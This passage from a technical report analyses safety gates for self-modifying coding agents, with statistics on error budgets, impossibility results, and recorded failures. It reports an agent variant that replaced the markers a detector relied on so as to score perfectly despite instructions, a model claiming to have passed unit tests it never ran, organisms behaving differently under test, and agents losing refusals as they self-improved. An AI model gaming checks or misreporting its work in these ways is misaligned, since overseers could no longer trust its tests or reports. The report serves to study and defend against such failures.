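|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Screening, then a 5% error limit per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Screening, then SGM's budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Screening, then a 5% error limit per test | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
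| 0.0001 | Screening, then SGM's budget | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, every run with a false commitment included a change that actually lowered performance. The results are good evidence for running a second, larger test after screening, but not for using the budget, since a separate 5 per cent limit for each test worked just as well and used slightly fewer resources. At the stricter tolerance, screening produced no errors, so the extra tests did not help.

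The two approaches gave different results in four other simulations, which included helpful, neutral and harmful changes. With a separate limit for each test, 3.4 to 4.0 per cent of runs had a false commitment, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 per cent under SGM's budget. Almost all the false commitments that the budget prevented were to changes with no effect. SGM also missed more improvements. When no change could gain more than 0.10, it accepted 0.3 useful changes per run instead of 1.3, and total improvement was about a quarter as large.

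Part of that loss came from the particular test, but much of it was unavoidable. By the tenth test, a change with a gain of 0.10 had a 4.6 per cent chance of passing, and Wu and colleagues calculate that no test limited to 512 observations could have raised this above 14.6 per cent. That is a lot of useful changes to lose in order to keep out changes that mostly do nothing, but the loss may be justified when a wrong approval means an unsafe variant.

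### A budget for risk that leaves the score free

SGM cannot cross a fitness valley, because each version it accepts must be better than the current one. The same statistics can instead support an absolute check on risk with only a different bet, as derived below. Wu and colleagues do not develop this version.

Let L be the highest acceptable risk. Each test run of a variant gives Y = 1 if it causes harm and Y = 0 if it does not. The gate starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

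1 + λ(L − Y)

where λ is a stake between 0 and 1/(1 − L), set in advance. If the variant's true risk r is L or more, the average factor is 1 + λ(L − r), which is at most 1. The total then does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. The gate stores the variant only if the total gets there. By the union bound, the archive ever contains a variant with a risk of L or more with probability at most δ.

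This calculation does not use a variant's score, so the search can keep a safe variant however low it scores. The limit also stays fixed, which prevents the drift that relative checks allow.

For a limit of 5 per cent, a suitable stake is 0.84. Each harmless run then multiplies the total by 1.042 and each harmful run multiplies it by 0.2, so one harmful run cancels the gain from about 39 harmless ones. The table assumes a budget of 5 per cent and SGM's schedule.

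| Test number | Error limit | Harmless runs in a row needed to pass | Average runs to pass if true risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 90 | about 150 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 187 | about 310 |
| 40 | 0.0030% | 253 | about 420 |
| 150 | 0.00022% | 316 | about 530 |

The 150th variant needs about three and a half times as many runs as the first, although its error limit is more than 11,000 times stricter. Variants with a true risk just under the 5 per cent risk limit are harder to approve. At this stake, the total tends to shrink if the true risk is above 2.5 per cent, so the gate would usually reject a variant at 4 per cent. With a smaller stake, the gate would eventually approve that variant, but even the first test would take more than 3,000 runs on average.

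For an archive of 40 variants, each with a risk of 1 per cent and an equal share of the budget, the gate would need about 10,800 test runs. If each test run cost as much as a SWE-bench problem did for the DGM, the total would be about $63,000, nearly three times the cost of the whole DGM run. The scheme would be much more practical with cheaper safety tests.

### A ceiling on safe acceptances

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a gate of this general kind must eventually either let unsafe changes through or stop improvement. He sets two conditions for safe self-improvement over an unlimited run:

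δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

Here δ_n is the false acceptance rate at step n, and TPR_n is the true positive rate, the chance that the gate accepts a safe change. The first condition limits total risk, and the second rules out a gate that stays safe by eventually rejecting everything.

The conflict arises when safe and unsafe changes overlap in whatever the gate measures. Any region of results that the gate accepts then contains some of both. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show that

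TPR_n ≤ C × δ_n^β

where β lies between 0 and 1 and C depends on how much the two groups overlap. If the false acceptance rate falls like 1/n^p, with p above 1, both sums are finite, so the second condition fails. SGM's schedule falls like 1/n² and would be subject to this result if the overlap stayed the same. Schedules that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), can satisfy both conditions.

A second result covers every schedule over a limited run. Suppose the gate's measurement follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) for safe changes and another for unsafe ones, with the same spread. The separation Δ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. With N proposals and a total of B for the false acceptance rates, the sum of the true positive rates is at most

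N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For 100 proposals, a total of 0.05 and a separation of 1, the calculation runs as follows:

B/N = 0.0005

Φ⁻¹(0.0005) = −3.29

−3.29 + 1 = −2.29

100 × Φ(−2.29) = 1.1

Even if all 100 changes were safe, the best possible gate would accept about one of them. This maximum rises very slowly as the run gets longer. With a larger total of 1, Scrivens calculates 9 acceptances from 100 proposals and 87 from a million.

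The figure of one acceptance is partly due to the risk budget B, which adds up the false acceptance rates as if every proposal were unsafe. If developers knew that only one in ten proposals was unsafe, they could allow a false acceptance rate ten times higher and still expect the same number of unsafe acceptances. The best gate would then accept about five of the 90 safe changes.

The separation makes a much larger difference, and repeated tests can increase it. If the overlap comes only from independent noise in each measurement, averaging m measurements multiplies the separation by √m. The same formula then gives these ceilings for 100 proposals and a total of 0.05:

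| Measurements per variant | Separation | Most safe changes accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 9.8 |
| 9 | 3 | 39 |
| 16 | 4 | 76 |
| 25 | 5 | 96 |

The risk test derived earlier avoids the ceiling by giving later variants more runs. A variant with a risk of 1 per cent always passes in the end, so both of Scrivens's conditions can hold. This is compatible with a proof by Wu and colleagues that, under SGM's kind of budget, the expected number of acceptances is finite if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from any one test can favour a change. For 512 observations per test, their upper bound on that number is far too large to predict when a real search would stop.

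More runs cannot help if the tests never trigger the dangerous behaviour, because safe and unsafe variants then give the same results however often developers repeat the tests. Scrivens's argument then applies fully. How severe the limit is for coding agents depends on why safe and unsafe variants look alike, and nobody has measured this.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports the companion experiments, which tried 18 gates on a difficult case, changes to a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. No gate met both conditions. One deep network classified all its training examples correctly, but its false acceptances on new changes summed to more than 50. On three other simulated robots, the measured separation was only 0.059 to 0.091. At 0.09, the ceiling for 100 proposals is 0.07 acceptances,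 hardly better than accepting at random.

Most of these gates judged a change from the network's parameters, without running the robot. When Scrivens gave three gates full access to the simulator that defined safety, two of them accepted no unsafe changes. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against judging a change only from its parameters, but weak evidence against testing its behaviour.

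Scrivens also limits the theory to continuous parameters and notes that it may not hold for discrete changes. Edits to an agent's code are discrete. He adds that ordinary gates may be good enough for runs of up to about 100 steps, roughly the length of the DGM's run, if the budget is generous.

### Proof instead of testing

Scrivens's way out is a sound verifier, a gate that accepts a change only when it can prove that the change is safe. Its false acceptance rate is zero, so nothing adds up. The simplest version starts from parameters that a full check has shown to be safe with some margin m, such as the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle. Suppose that moving the parameters by a distance d can never shift the robot's path by more than K × d. Every set of parameters within a distance of

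m / K

is then safe as well. The verifier only has to measure how far a change has moved, and like the risk test above it ignores the score, so it allows fitness valleys.

In the robot experiment this distance was 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 changes in a run, and none was unsafe. But those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones Scrivens had used to test the other gates. Changes of the original size would typically have landed about 21 times too far away, and the verifier would have rejected nearly all of them.

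To go further, the system can move to the best point inside the safe region, run the full check there and draw a new region around it. Scrivens did this 42 times while training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and detected no violations. If the full check can be wrong, its errors add up over the moves as they do in an archive.

Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 parameters added to it. He counted the model as safe if its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice the starting value. All 50 random changes inside the region were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were unsafe.

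The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Scrivens estimated the constant K from 100 random probes, with a fivefold safety factor, so he calls the result conditional. His figures would give a radius m/K of 97, but he capped it at 2.53, so the test does not show that the estimated constant alone would have produced a safe region. His formally derived bound for GPT-2 gives a radius of 0.00018 per layer, enough for three or four training steps. Low perplexity also does not show that a model avoids harmful behaviour.

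For an agent that edits its own scaffold, distance is a poor guide to safety, because changing one character of code can change everything the agent does. Proofs would have to cover narrower properties, such as whether a variant can reach the network. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if candidates can depend on the gate, any gate that always gives an answer and accepts only real improvements must reject some of them. Proofs of such results usually involve a candidate that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts.

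### Budgets in working agents

Two later frameworks apply similar ideas to agents that rewrite their scaffolds. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a coding agent whose gate for scaffold changes builds on SGM. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and estimates a cautious lower limit for the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for the way an edit can change the results it is judged on, and accepts the edit if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss. SEA can therefore get through a very small drop in performance on the way to a better version, but repeated small losses could add up.

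Its schedule has no fixed end:

δ_k = δ / [3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)]

The 150th test gets about 1/12,800 of the budget, compared with 1/22,650 under SGM's schedule. The shares shrink slowly enough to fall within the exception to Scrivens's first result. Sengupta found that an obvious alternative, using 2 instead of 3.39, would overspend the budget by 69 per cent. Each part of the gate uses published statistical methods, but he does not prove that the overall guarantee holds when the agent writes its own proposals and its edits change later results.

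In practice the gate accepted no changes. Sengupta ran it alone on 52 SWE-bench problems, and the agent solved 36, the best result in the comparison. This agent was effectively the same as the control, which solved 29, so the seven-problem gap arose by chance. The gap is larger than the five-problem gain that Sengupta attributes to SEA's full set of algorithms on the same model, which also comes from single runs. He left the gate out of the full system because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other components combined.

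The second framework, from *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), separates tasks the agent fails from tasks it already solves. Wu and colleagues discuss it under its earlier name, Safe Harness. It accepts a change only if the change improves results enough on the failed tasks and alters results on the solved tasks by no more than a set amount. The gain must also be large enough to cover the largest permitted loss and the measurement error. As in SGM, the error limits for the separate steps add up to a limit for the whole run. The adopted changes must also raise overall performance, so this rule excludes fitness valleys too.

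The rule also stops working as an agent gets better. Suppose an agent solves 90 per cent of its tasks, and the permitted change on those tasks is 10 per cent. The gate has to allow for a loss of nine percentage points, but the agent can gain at most ten, so approval is impossible if measurement error exceeds one point. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that lets the agent improve further by subtracting the measured loss instead of the largest permitted loss. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap as performance approaches 100 per cent.

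Cai and colleagues tried the approach on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science problems, with 288 attempts to generate a change and 48 validation tasks for each decision. The gate approved two changes. When they tested the candidates again on other tasks, about 95 of the 288 appeared to meet the target, although the estimates were uncertain. They tested three of the promising rejected changes further and confirmed a gain of at least 5.5 percentage points for one. The gate had rejected it because 48 tasks did not provide enough evidence.

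## What has gone wrong when systems modified themselves repeatedly?

The error rates in the previous section assume that a test measures the same thing for every variant. In some recorded runs this stopped being true, because the search produced variants that did well on a test without having the property the test was supposed to measure. In other runs nobody tested for safety during the search, and the agents became less safe while they improved at their tasks. Some of these faults came from a single modification, and others built up over many.

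### A perfect score from a disabled detector

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the DGM's agents, sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. Sakana AI describes a log in which an agent reported passing unit tests it had never run, and later steps relied on that report. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 iterations to see whether it could remove this fault.

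Each variant attempted three SWE-bench problems. On each problem it could earn one point if the log contained no invented tool use, and then up to one more if it used real tools in every call to the model. The variant's score was its average over the three problems, with a maximum of 2. To detect invented tool use, the agent's code added special markers to its record of every real tool call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had copied the format without running anything.

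Variant 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the test. Changes in its lineage first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several ways of dealing with invented results, such as deleting them from the output. Variant 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second replaced the markers the detector relied on with a different record format, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector could then no longer find invented tool results, although the model could still produce them.

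A single change introduced this fault. A gate that selected variants by this score would have chosen variant 114 over variant 96. A comment in the patch describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which looks like routine tidying, so a reviewer would have had to know what the markers were for to notice the fault.

The team found the problem through the archive's record of changes, but only after the search had stored the variant with a perfect score. The archive holds the patch behind every variant, so the team needed to read only two patches to trace the whole lineage of variant 114, and the second showed the missing markers. Sakana AI credits this record with the quick discovery, but says that preventing such cheating needs more work.

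A fault like this can also spread beyond a variant's own descendants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers, describes a search for program repairs that compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate in the population a perfect score.

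### Organisms that stopped copying themselves under test

The same collection includes an early case of a check on single changes that failed over many generations. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without faster replication affecting the results.

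He therefore made the system pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminate the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. In this report's terms, this was a relative check with no tolerance. If the measurements had been accurate, replication rates could never have risen.

The organisms' replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria had been using a test environment to remove mutants that replicated faster than their parents, and he found that it always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they looked slower than their parents and passed. Outside the test, they replicated faster than before.

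Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that organisms met in normal life. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms had evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it still gained part of the advantage. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, during the run, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

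Ofria allowed no increases, so this failure cannot be explained by the small permitted increases that cause drift under other relative checks. His check relied on variants behaving the same way in use as in tests, and they did not. The anecdote gives no generation counts or replication rates, so we cannot tell from it how quickly such a check fails. It does show that the failure requires no planning, because these organisms were far too simple to know they were being tested.

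### Safety losses in language-model agents

Measurements from recent agents are more detailed. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after several kinds of self-improvement. These systems improved their performance with no safety gate, so the results show what can happen without one. The table gives results from two of the experiments, both scored on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code.

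| What the agent changed | Number of updates | Requests refused | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its memory of past coding strategies | 3 rounds | 99.4%, then 54.4% | 0.6%, then 20.6% |
| Its workflow for coding tasks | 20 iterations | 36.3%, then 5.6% | 54.4%, then 83.1% |

The memory experiment used Qwen3-Coder-480B and ordinary software problems. After three rounds, the agent left a quarter of the harmful requests neither refused nor fulfilled, so the rise in fulfilled requests understates the loss of caution. Shao and colleagues report safety only before the first round and after the last, so it is unclear whether most of the loss happened in a single round.

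In the workflow experiment, a single change could account for almost the whole loss. The search began with one model call per task and ended with a workflow that made three separate attempts and picked one answer. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step could favour a more detailed but more harmful answer. If the three attempts were independent and each refused 36.3 per cent of requests, all three would refuse with probability

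0.363³ = 0.048

or 4.8 per cent, close to the 5.6 per cent observed. The chance that at least one attempt fulfilled the request would be about 90 per cent, a little above the observed 83. Real attempts by the same model are not independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Even so, the agent could have become much less safe without any single attempt becoming more harmful. The final workflow also looked innocuous, so a reviewer might well have approved it.

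Two experiments tracked safety as the systems changed. In one, Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters trained for 200 steps on coding problems they had generated, and Shao and colleagues tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In the other, a customer-service agent accumulated memories over 100 rounds. It appeared stable until its safety collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to offer refunds to get good ratings. Each test used only ten queries, so a small earlier decline could have gone unnoticed, but the logs support a sudden change.

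Some failures arose because an agent misused a sound component. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, in which an agent could build a tool for the first task and reuse it in a riskier second one. Across eight language models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. In 34.5 per cent of the second tasks the tool was vulnerable, and in 31 per cent the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, for example by skipping a security check. A review of the new tool alone would have missed almost half the failures.

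Repairs recovered only part of the loss. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, just over a quarter of the way back to the starting level.

### How slow drift escapes a comparison with the parent

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed Qwen, Gemma and Llama models through 500 steps of self-training with two algorithms. Refusal rates fell by roughly 25 percentage points, to about 70 to 75 per cent. The paper predicts a further collapse in longer runs, but it reports that the rates had stabilised by the end of these runs, which is some evidence against that prediction.

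A loss of 25 points over 500 steps averages 0.05 points per step, which is too small for any practical test to find by comparing each version with its predecessor. If refusal rates are around 85 per cent and the two versions answer separate sets of prompts, developers would need about a million prompts per version to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.05 points. The total loss is easy to see because, with only 100 prompts each, the gap between the first and last versions would be about five times its standard error.

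Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring but much weaker evidence in *SAHOO*. They ran Qwen3-8B for up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. Their "goal drift index", which combined changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and the overall distribution of outputs, averaged 0.32 to 0.35 in the three areas, below a limit of 0.44. Drift trended upwards on 68 tasks and was flat or fell on the other 121. The coding and mathematics tasks produced no constraint violations, but the 63 truthfulness tasks produced 170, more than half of them fabrications.

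The cycles seem to have revised answers rather than the system that produced them, so they are only loosely comparable to a lineage of agents. The index can also rise when nothing has gone wrong, because a corrected answer differs from the original. The procedure stopped a task once its index passed the limit, which helps keep the averages low. The paper also gives contradictory figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent. Its results therefore cannot show that drift in self-modifying agents usually stays small.

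### Every measured step up, the real result down

A gate can work as designed and still approve a steady decline if the score it uses leaves something out. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves this for a benchmark with a time limit. The true score counts the tasks a program would eventually solve, while the measured score counts only those it solves within the limit. The proof constructs a sequence of updates that begins with a measured score of 0 and a true score of 2k. The first then climbs and the second drops until both equal k.

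For example, suppose a program can solve 20 tasks, but too slowly for any of them to count toward its score. Each update speeds up one task enough to count and breaks another that is still too slow. After ten updates, the score has risen from 0 to 10, but the program can solve only 10 tasks. A gate that detected score improvements perfectly would approve all ten updates. Noise in a reused test can produce a similar result, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) points out that early gains can be lost this way.

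Safeguards are especially easy to lose in this way. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies safeguards that the score barely measures. Suppose an agent's prompt tells it to ask before deleting files, and the current language model would ask anyway. Removing the instruction changes no test result, so the edit can pass. *Masked Erosion* notes that, as long as the model stays the same, the deletion also passes checks that compare the edited safeguard's behaviour with a reference. The harm may appear only when developers switch to a model that needs the instruction, and the switch would then seem to be the cause.

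The chance of losing a safeguard grows with every useless edit that passes. Suppose a run accepts 17 edits, about as many as ZayxShawn's small models accepted, and each edit has a 1 in 20 chance of removing a particular safeguard that the tests do not cover. By the end, 58 per cent of such runs would have lost the safeguard. The 1 in 20 is an assumption, since nobody has published a rate for DGM-like systems.

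A fault introduced in one step can also remain after its cause is gone. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with *Hyperagents* in which descendants inherited an insecure instruction and kept it after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

### Why a gate selects for whatever passes it

A gate inside a search removes variants that fail and lets the search build on those that pass. Some variants pass because they are safe, and others because the test never triggers their fault. The gate gives both kinds the same chance to have descendants.

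Gong and colleagues express the effect of selection on risk, mentioned earlier, as a formula. For a set of candidate changes to the same parent, the selection-induced risk shift is

Δ = (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …) − (q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …)

Here r is the risk of each candidate under a fixed reference test, q is its share of the proposals and p is its share after selection. For their example of a search that always selects the riskier of two equally likely proposals, the formula gives

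(0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.30) − (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.10

A negative result would mean that selection had removed risk. To calculate the shift, developers have to keep and test the rejected candidates, but the DGM discards children that fail its storage condition. The reference test also has to differ from the gate's own test, because if both miss the same fault, r is wrong for the variants that matter most.

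A useful gate can still concentrate hidden faults, as an invented example shows. Suppose a search produces 1,000 variants, of which 900 are safe, 90 are unsafe in ways the tests usually detect, and 10 are unsafe in ways the tests never trigger. The gate passes 95 per cent of the safe variants, 2 per cent of the detectable ones and 95 per cent of the hidden ones.

| Kind of variant | Proposed | Passed |
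|---|---|---|
| Safe | 900 | 855 |
| Unsafe, detectable | 90 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe, hidden | 10 | 9.5 |

The gate cuts the share of unsafe variants from 10 per cent to 1.3 per cent, so the risk shift is negative and the gate is well worth having. But hidden faults make up 84 per cent of the unsafe variants that pass, compared with 10 per cent of those proposed.

The share of variants with a hidden fault can then grow if the fault also helps a variant become a parent, for instance by raising its score. Suppose the tenth variant in an archive has a fault that makes it twice as likely as variants without the fault to be picked as a parent, and all its descendants inherit both the fault and this advantage. By the time the archive holds 40 variants, nine or ten of them have the fault on average, compared with four if the search picks parents uniformly. Neither calculation comes from the papers above,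 but both follow the pattern of Ofria's organisms, where the only faster replicators that got past the gate were those it could not detect.

### Hidden tests and protected evaluators

Hiding the test from the variants reduces gaming but does not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues hid the functions that checked for invented tool use while the agents modified themselves, and found that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see them. Variant 114 gamed the test even though the functions were hidden. Ofria's organisms could not read their test, but selection still favoured those that happened to respond to patterns in it.

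Random inputs remove the regularities, and repeated runs make it harder for occasional misbehaviour to escape. Suppose a variant does something useful but forbidden in a share q of its runs, and the gate rejects it if this happens in any of n test runs. The variant passes with probability (1 − q)^n. Selection then most strongly favours the value of q that maximises

q × (1 − q)^n

which is q = 1/(n + 1). For a single test run this is one half, the same rate as in the example of the organisms. For 77 runs, the length of the shorter test in the previous section, it is 1.3 per cent, and 37 per cent of such variants would pass. More runs therefore don't stop selection for passing, but they push the forbidden behaviour down to a rate well below the 5 per cent limit. This works only if the test runs are a fair sample of real use.

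Developers can also put the evaluator out of the variants' reach. This would have protected the answer files in the program-repair search. It was not enough for the DGM, because the hidden detector relied on markers written by code that the variants could edit. The evidence an evaluator relies on needs the same protection. The DGM's sandbox could have recorded the tool calls itself, and the test could have compared that record with the agent's account.

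A protected evaluator can still share blind spots with the variants. Gong and colleagues warn that changing the prompt or the judge is not enough to make an evaluation independent, because models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. A long search also has many chances to find a fixed evaluator's weaknesses.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

Replacing the evaluator during the run would give the search less time to exploit any one set of weaknesses. But Gong and colleagues note that an evaluator's blind spots may get worse if developers revise it using outputs it has already selected. Scores can also rise because the evaluator has become more lenient.

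*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) limits these risks by dividing the search into periods called epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents while the search develops possible replacements for it. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the old evaluator with the challengers on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor. A challenger takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher.

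The cautious estimate is a low quantile of the range of accuracies that fit the results. At the 5 per cent quantile, a challenger that judges 8 of 10 examples correctly gets an estimate of about 53 per cent. The current evaluator, with 75 correct out of 100, gets about 67 per cent and is not replaced. If every estimate is within η of the true accuracy, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the old evaluator. These losses could add up over many replacements if the system re-estimated every evaluator's accuracy each time. If it keeps the earlier estimates, the total loss is also at most 2η, because each new evaluator's estimate is at least as high as the last.

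After replacing its evaluator, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and rescores old agents when the search needs them. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report in a blog post that when they kept the old scores in a control experiment, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking. They space replacements increasingly far apart to limit rescoring. If each epoch ends after twice as many evaluations as the last, rescoring takes at most twice the search's evaluation budget. A safety gate could similarly let an approval lapse when a better test arrives.

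The method also directly counters selection for passing by turning an evaluator's past mistakes into tests for later evaluators. In one experiment, AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. When a new reviewer took over, the search collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them, while still scoring those reviewers on the anchor. The resulting reviewer was about equally strict with both kinds of paper.

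The effect on the agents is harder to judge. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted, on average, 21.8 per cent of papers from a search with fixed evaluators and 40.5 per cent of papers from the best writer that evolved with its reviewers. All four accepted more of the latter, but a writer selected to satisfy one AI reviewer may have learned what AI reviewers in general tend to accept. The gains were smaller in mathematics, where Iacob and colleagues describe the grader as harder to fool. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-built one, but a smaller share of its proofs received full marks (48.3 against 55.0 per cent).

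Coding gives a more objective comparison because held-out tests decide the result. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the evolved coder solved 82.1 per cent of problems, and the coder from the search with fixed evaluators solved 75.0 per cent. Both percentages are consistent with a set of 28 problems, which would make the difference only two problems.

None of these evaluators judged safety. An anchor for a safety gate would have to contain examples of the dangerous behaviour, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators are still limited by what the anchor can measure. If the anchor has no example of a fault, a challenger that could detect the fault gains no advantage, so the fault can survive every change of evaluator.

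## What would it mean to check a lineage?

Checking a lineage can mean looking back, looking forward or tracing a fault. To look back, developers compare a variant with a fixed earlier version instead of its parent. To look forward, they judge it by the variants that may descend from it. After a failure, they trace the fault to the ancestor that introduced it and stop the search from using that ancestor and all its descendants. Developers could look back and trace faults with the archives that exist today. Looking forward would help most with dangerous tendencies that stay hidden in a weak variant, but nobody can do it accurately until the descendants exist.

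### Comparing a variant with a fixed version

A reference version is an earlier variant that developers have fully tested and use as the comparison for later ones. Comparing later variants with it prevents bio-creep, because increases too small to fail a comparison with the parent still add up in the comparison with the reference version.

The larger difference, between the latest version and the reference version, is also easier to measure, as the slow fall in refusal rates showed. If a lineage's risk is around 3 per cent and rises by half a percentage point with each modification, developers would have to run a child and its parent about 9,300 times each for the difference to reach two standard errors. After four modifications, the risk is two points above the reference version's, and about 580 runs of each version are enough to show the difference.

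### How often a full test is due

Full tests are expensive, so developers will want to skip some variants. How many they can skip depends on how far the lineage is from the limit. Let r be the tested risk of the reference version, L the highest acceptable risk and s the most that one modification can add. After k modifications the risk is at most r + ks, so it stays within the limit as long as

k ≤ (L − r) / s

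If the reference version is at 1 per cent, the limit is 5 per cent and each modification adds at most one percentage point, then k is 4, so developers need a full test at least every four modifications. This spacing rule is new to this report, but it follows from the earlier formula for drift.

The interval between full tests shrinks as a lineage approaches the limit. If the risk actually rises by half a point each time, the fourth variant tests at 3 per cent, which leaves room for two more modifications. The next full test shows 4 per cent, which leaves room for one, and the test after that shows 4.5 per cent. From then on, every child needs a full test before the search stores it.

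Developers can make the latest fully tested variant the new reference version, as long as they keep the same limit. If they instead allowed a rise of four percentage points from each new reference version, the risk could go from 1 to 5 to 9 per cent, and the drift would return in larger steps.

In an archive, developers have to count modifications separately along each lineage, because a full test of one variant does not cover its siblings. This still requires far fewer full tests than testing every variant. If a search picks parents uniformly at random and stores every child, about 31 of the first 40 variants are within four modifications of the start. On average, about three of the variants exactly four modifications away become parents. If developers fully tested those three before using them as parents, and each still had a 1 per cent risk, they would need about four full tests, including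 the one for the starting variant, instead of 40.

### When the bound on a step is only an estimate

That saving depends on knowing s, and nothing about editing code limits how much risk one edit can add. Developers would have to estimate s from earlier modifications. If none of 50 earlier modifications added more than one point, the true share that do could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The chance that at least one of the next four adds more than one point could then be as high as 21 per cent. To lower that figure to 5 per cent, developers would need about 234 earlier modifications, none adding more than one point. That is almost three times as many modifications as the main DGM run attempted.

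Errors in measurement shorten the interval too. A reference version that causes harm in 5 of 500 runs has a measured risk of 1 per cent, but its true risk could be about 2.1 per cent. If the largest rise per modification could also be 1.5 points instead of one, the rule gives

(5 − 2.1) / 1.5 = 1.9

Only one modification is then certain to stay within the limit, instead of four.

A single large jump in harm can defeat the rule. In the earlier four-variant example, the observed harm was 0.4 per cent for W, 2 per cent for X, 4 per cent for Y and 16 per cent for Z. Developers who fully tested W and assumed that each later modification would add at most one percentage point would schedule the next full test for the fourth modification after W. Z is the third, so it could enter the archive without a full test.

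A short test of every variant would cover most of this gap. If Z causes harm in 16 per cent of runs, a test of 18 runs has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one harmful run. The same test has a 17 per cent chance of including one for a variant that causes harm in only 1 per cent of runs, so a harmful run should lead to a full test, not to rejection. A lineage check needs both short tests, which are good at catching large jumps, and spaced comparisons with a reference version, which are good at catching slow drift.

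### Judging a variant by its possible descendants

A comparison with W would pass both X and Y if the limit is 5 per cent, although they carry the tendency that makes Z dangerous. To stop the lineage earlier, developers would have to judge X by what the search may build from it. CMP, the measure behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine, does this for performance by taking the best score that a clade is expected to reach. Replacing the score with risk gives a definition that is new here:

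clade risk of a = E[max r(a′)]

Here r is true risk, and a′ ranges over a and every descendant a will have when the search ends. The clade risk of X is at least 2 per cent, because that is X's own risk. If the search were certain to build Y and Z from X, and nothing riskier, X's clade risk would be 16 per cent.

A clade's risk could also be measured as an expected value instead of a maximum. Wang and colleagues define CMP, in its general form, as the expected performance of whichever clade member the search would finally select, which may not be the best one. The matching risk measure would be the expected risk of the variant that developers take out of the clade and release. That measure would suit a release gate, but the maximum suits a parent gate better because even an unreleased variant can do harm during the search.

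Developers most need to know a variant's clade risk when they store it, but they can't observe it then because the variant has no descendants. The only evidence is the variant's own test results, and X passes. Developers could first build a few trial descendants in a sandbox, but at the DGM run's cost of about $275 per iteration, ten for each of 40 variants would cost about $110,000. That is five times the cost of the run itself, before any safety tests.

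Ten descendants may not be enough either. If one descendant in 50 becomes dangerous, a group of ten would contain no dangerous ones 82 per cent of the time. Developers would have to build 149 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

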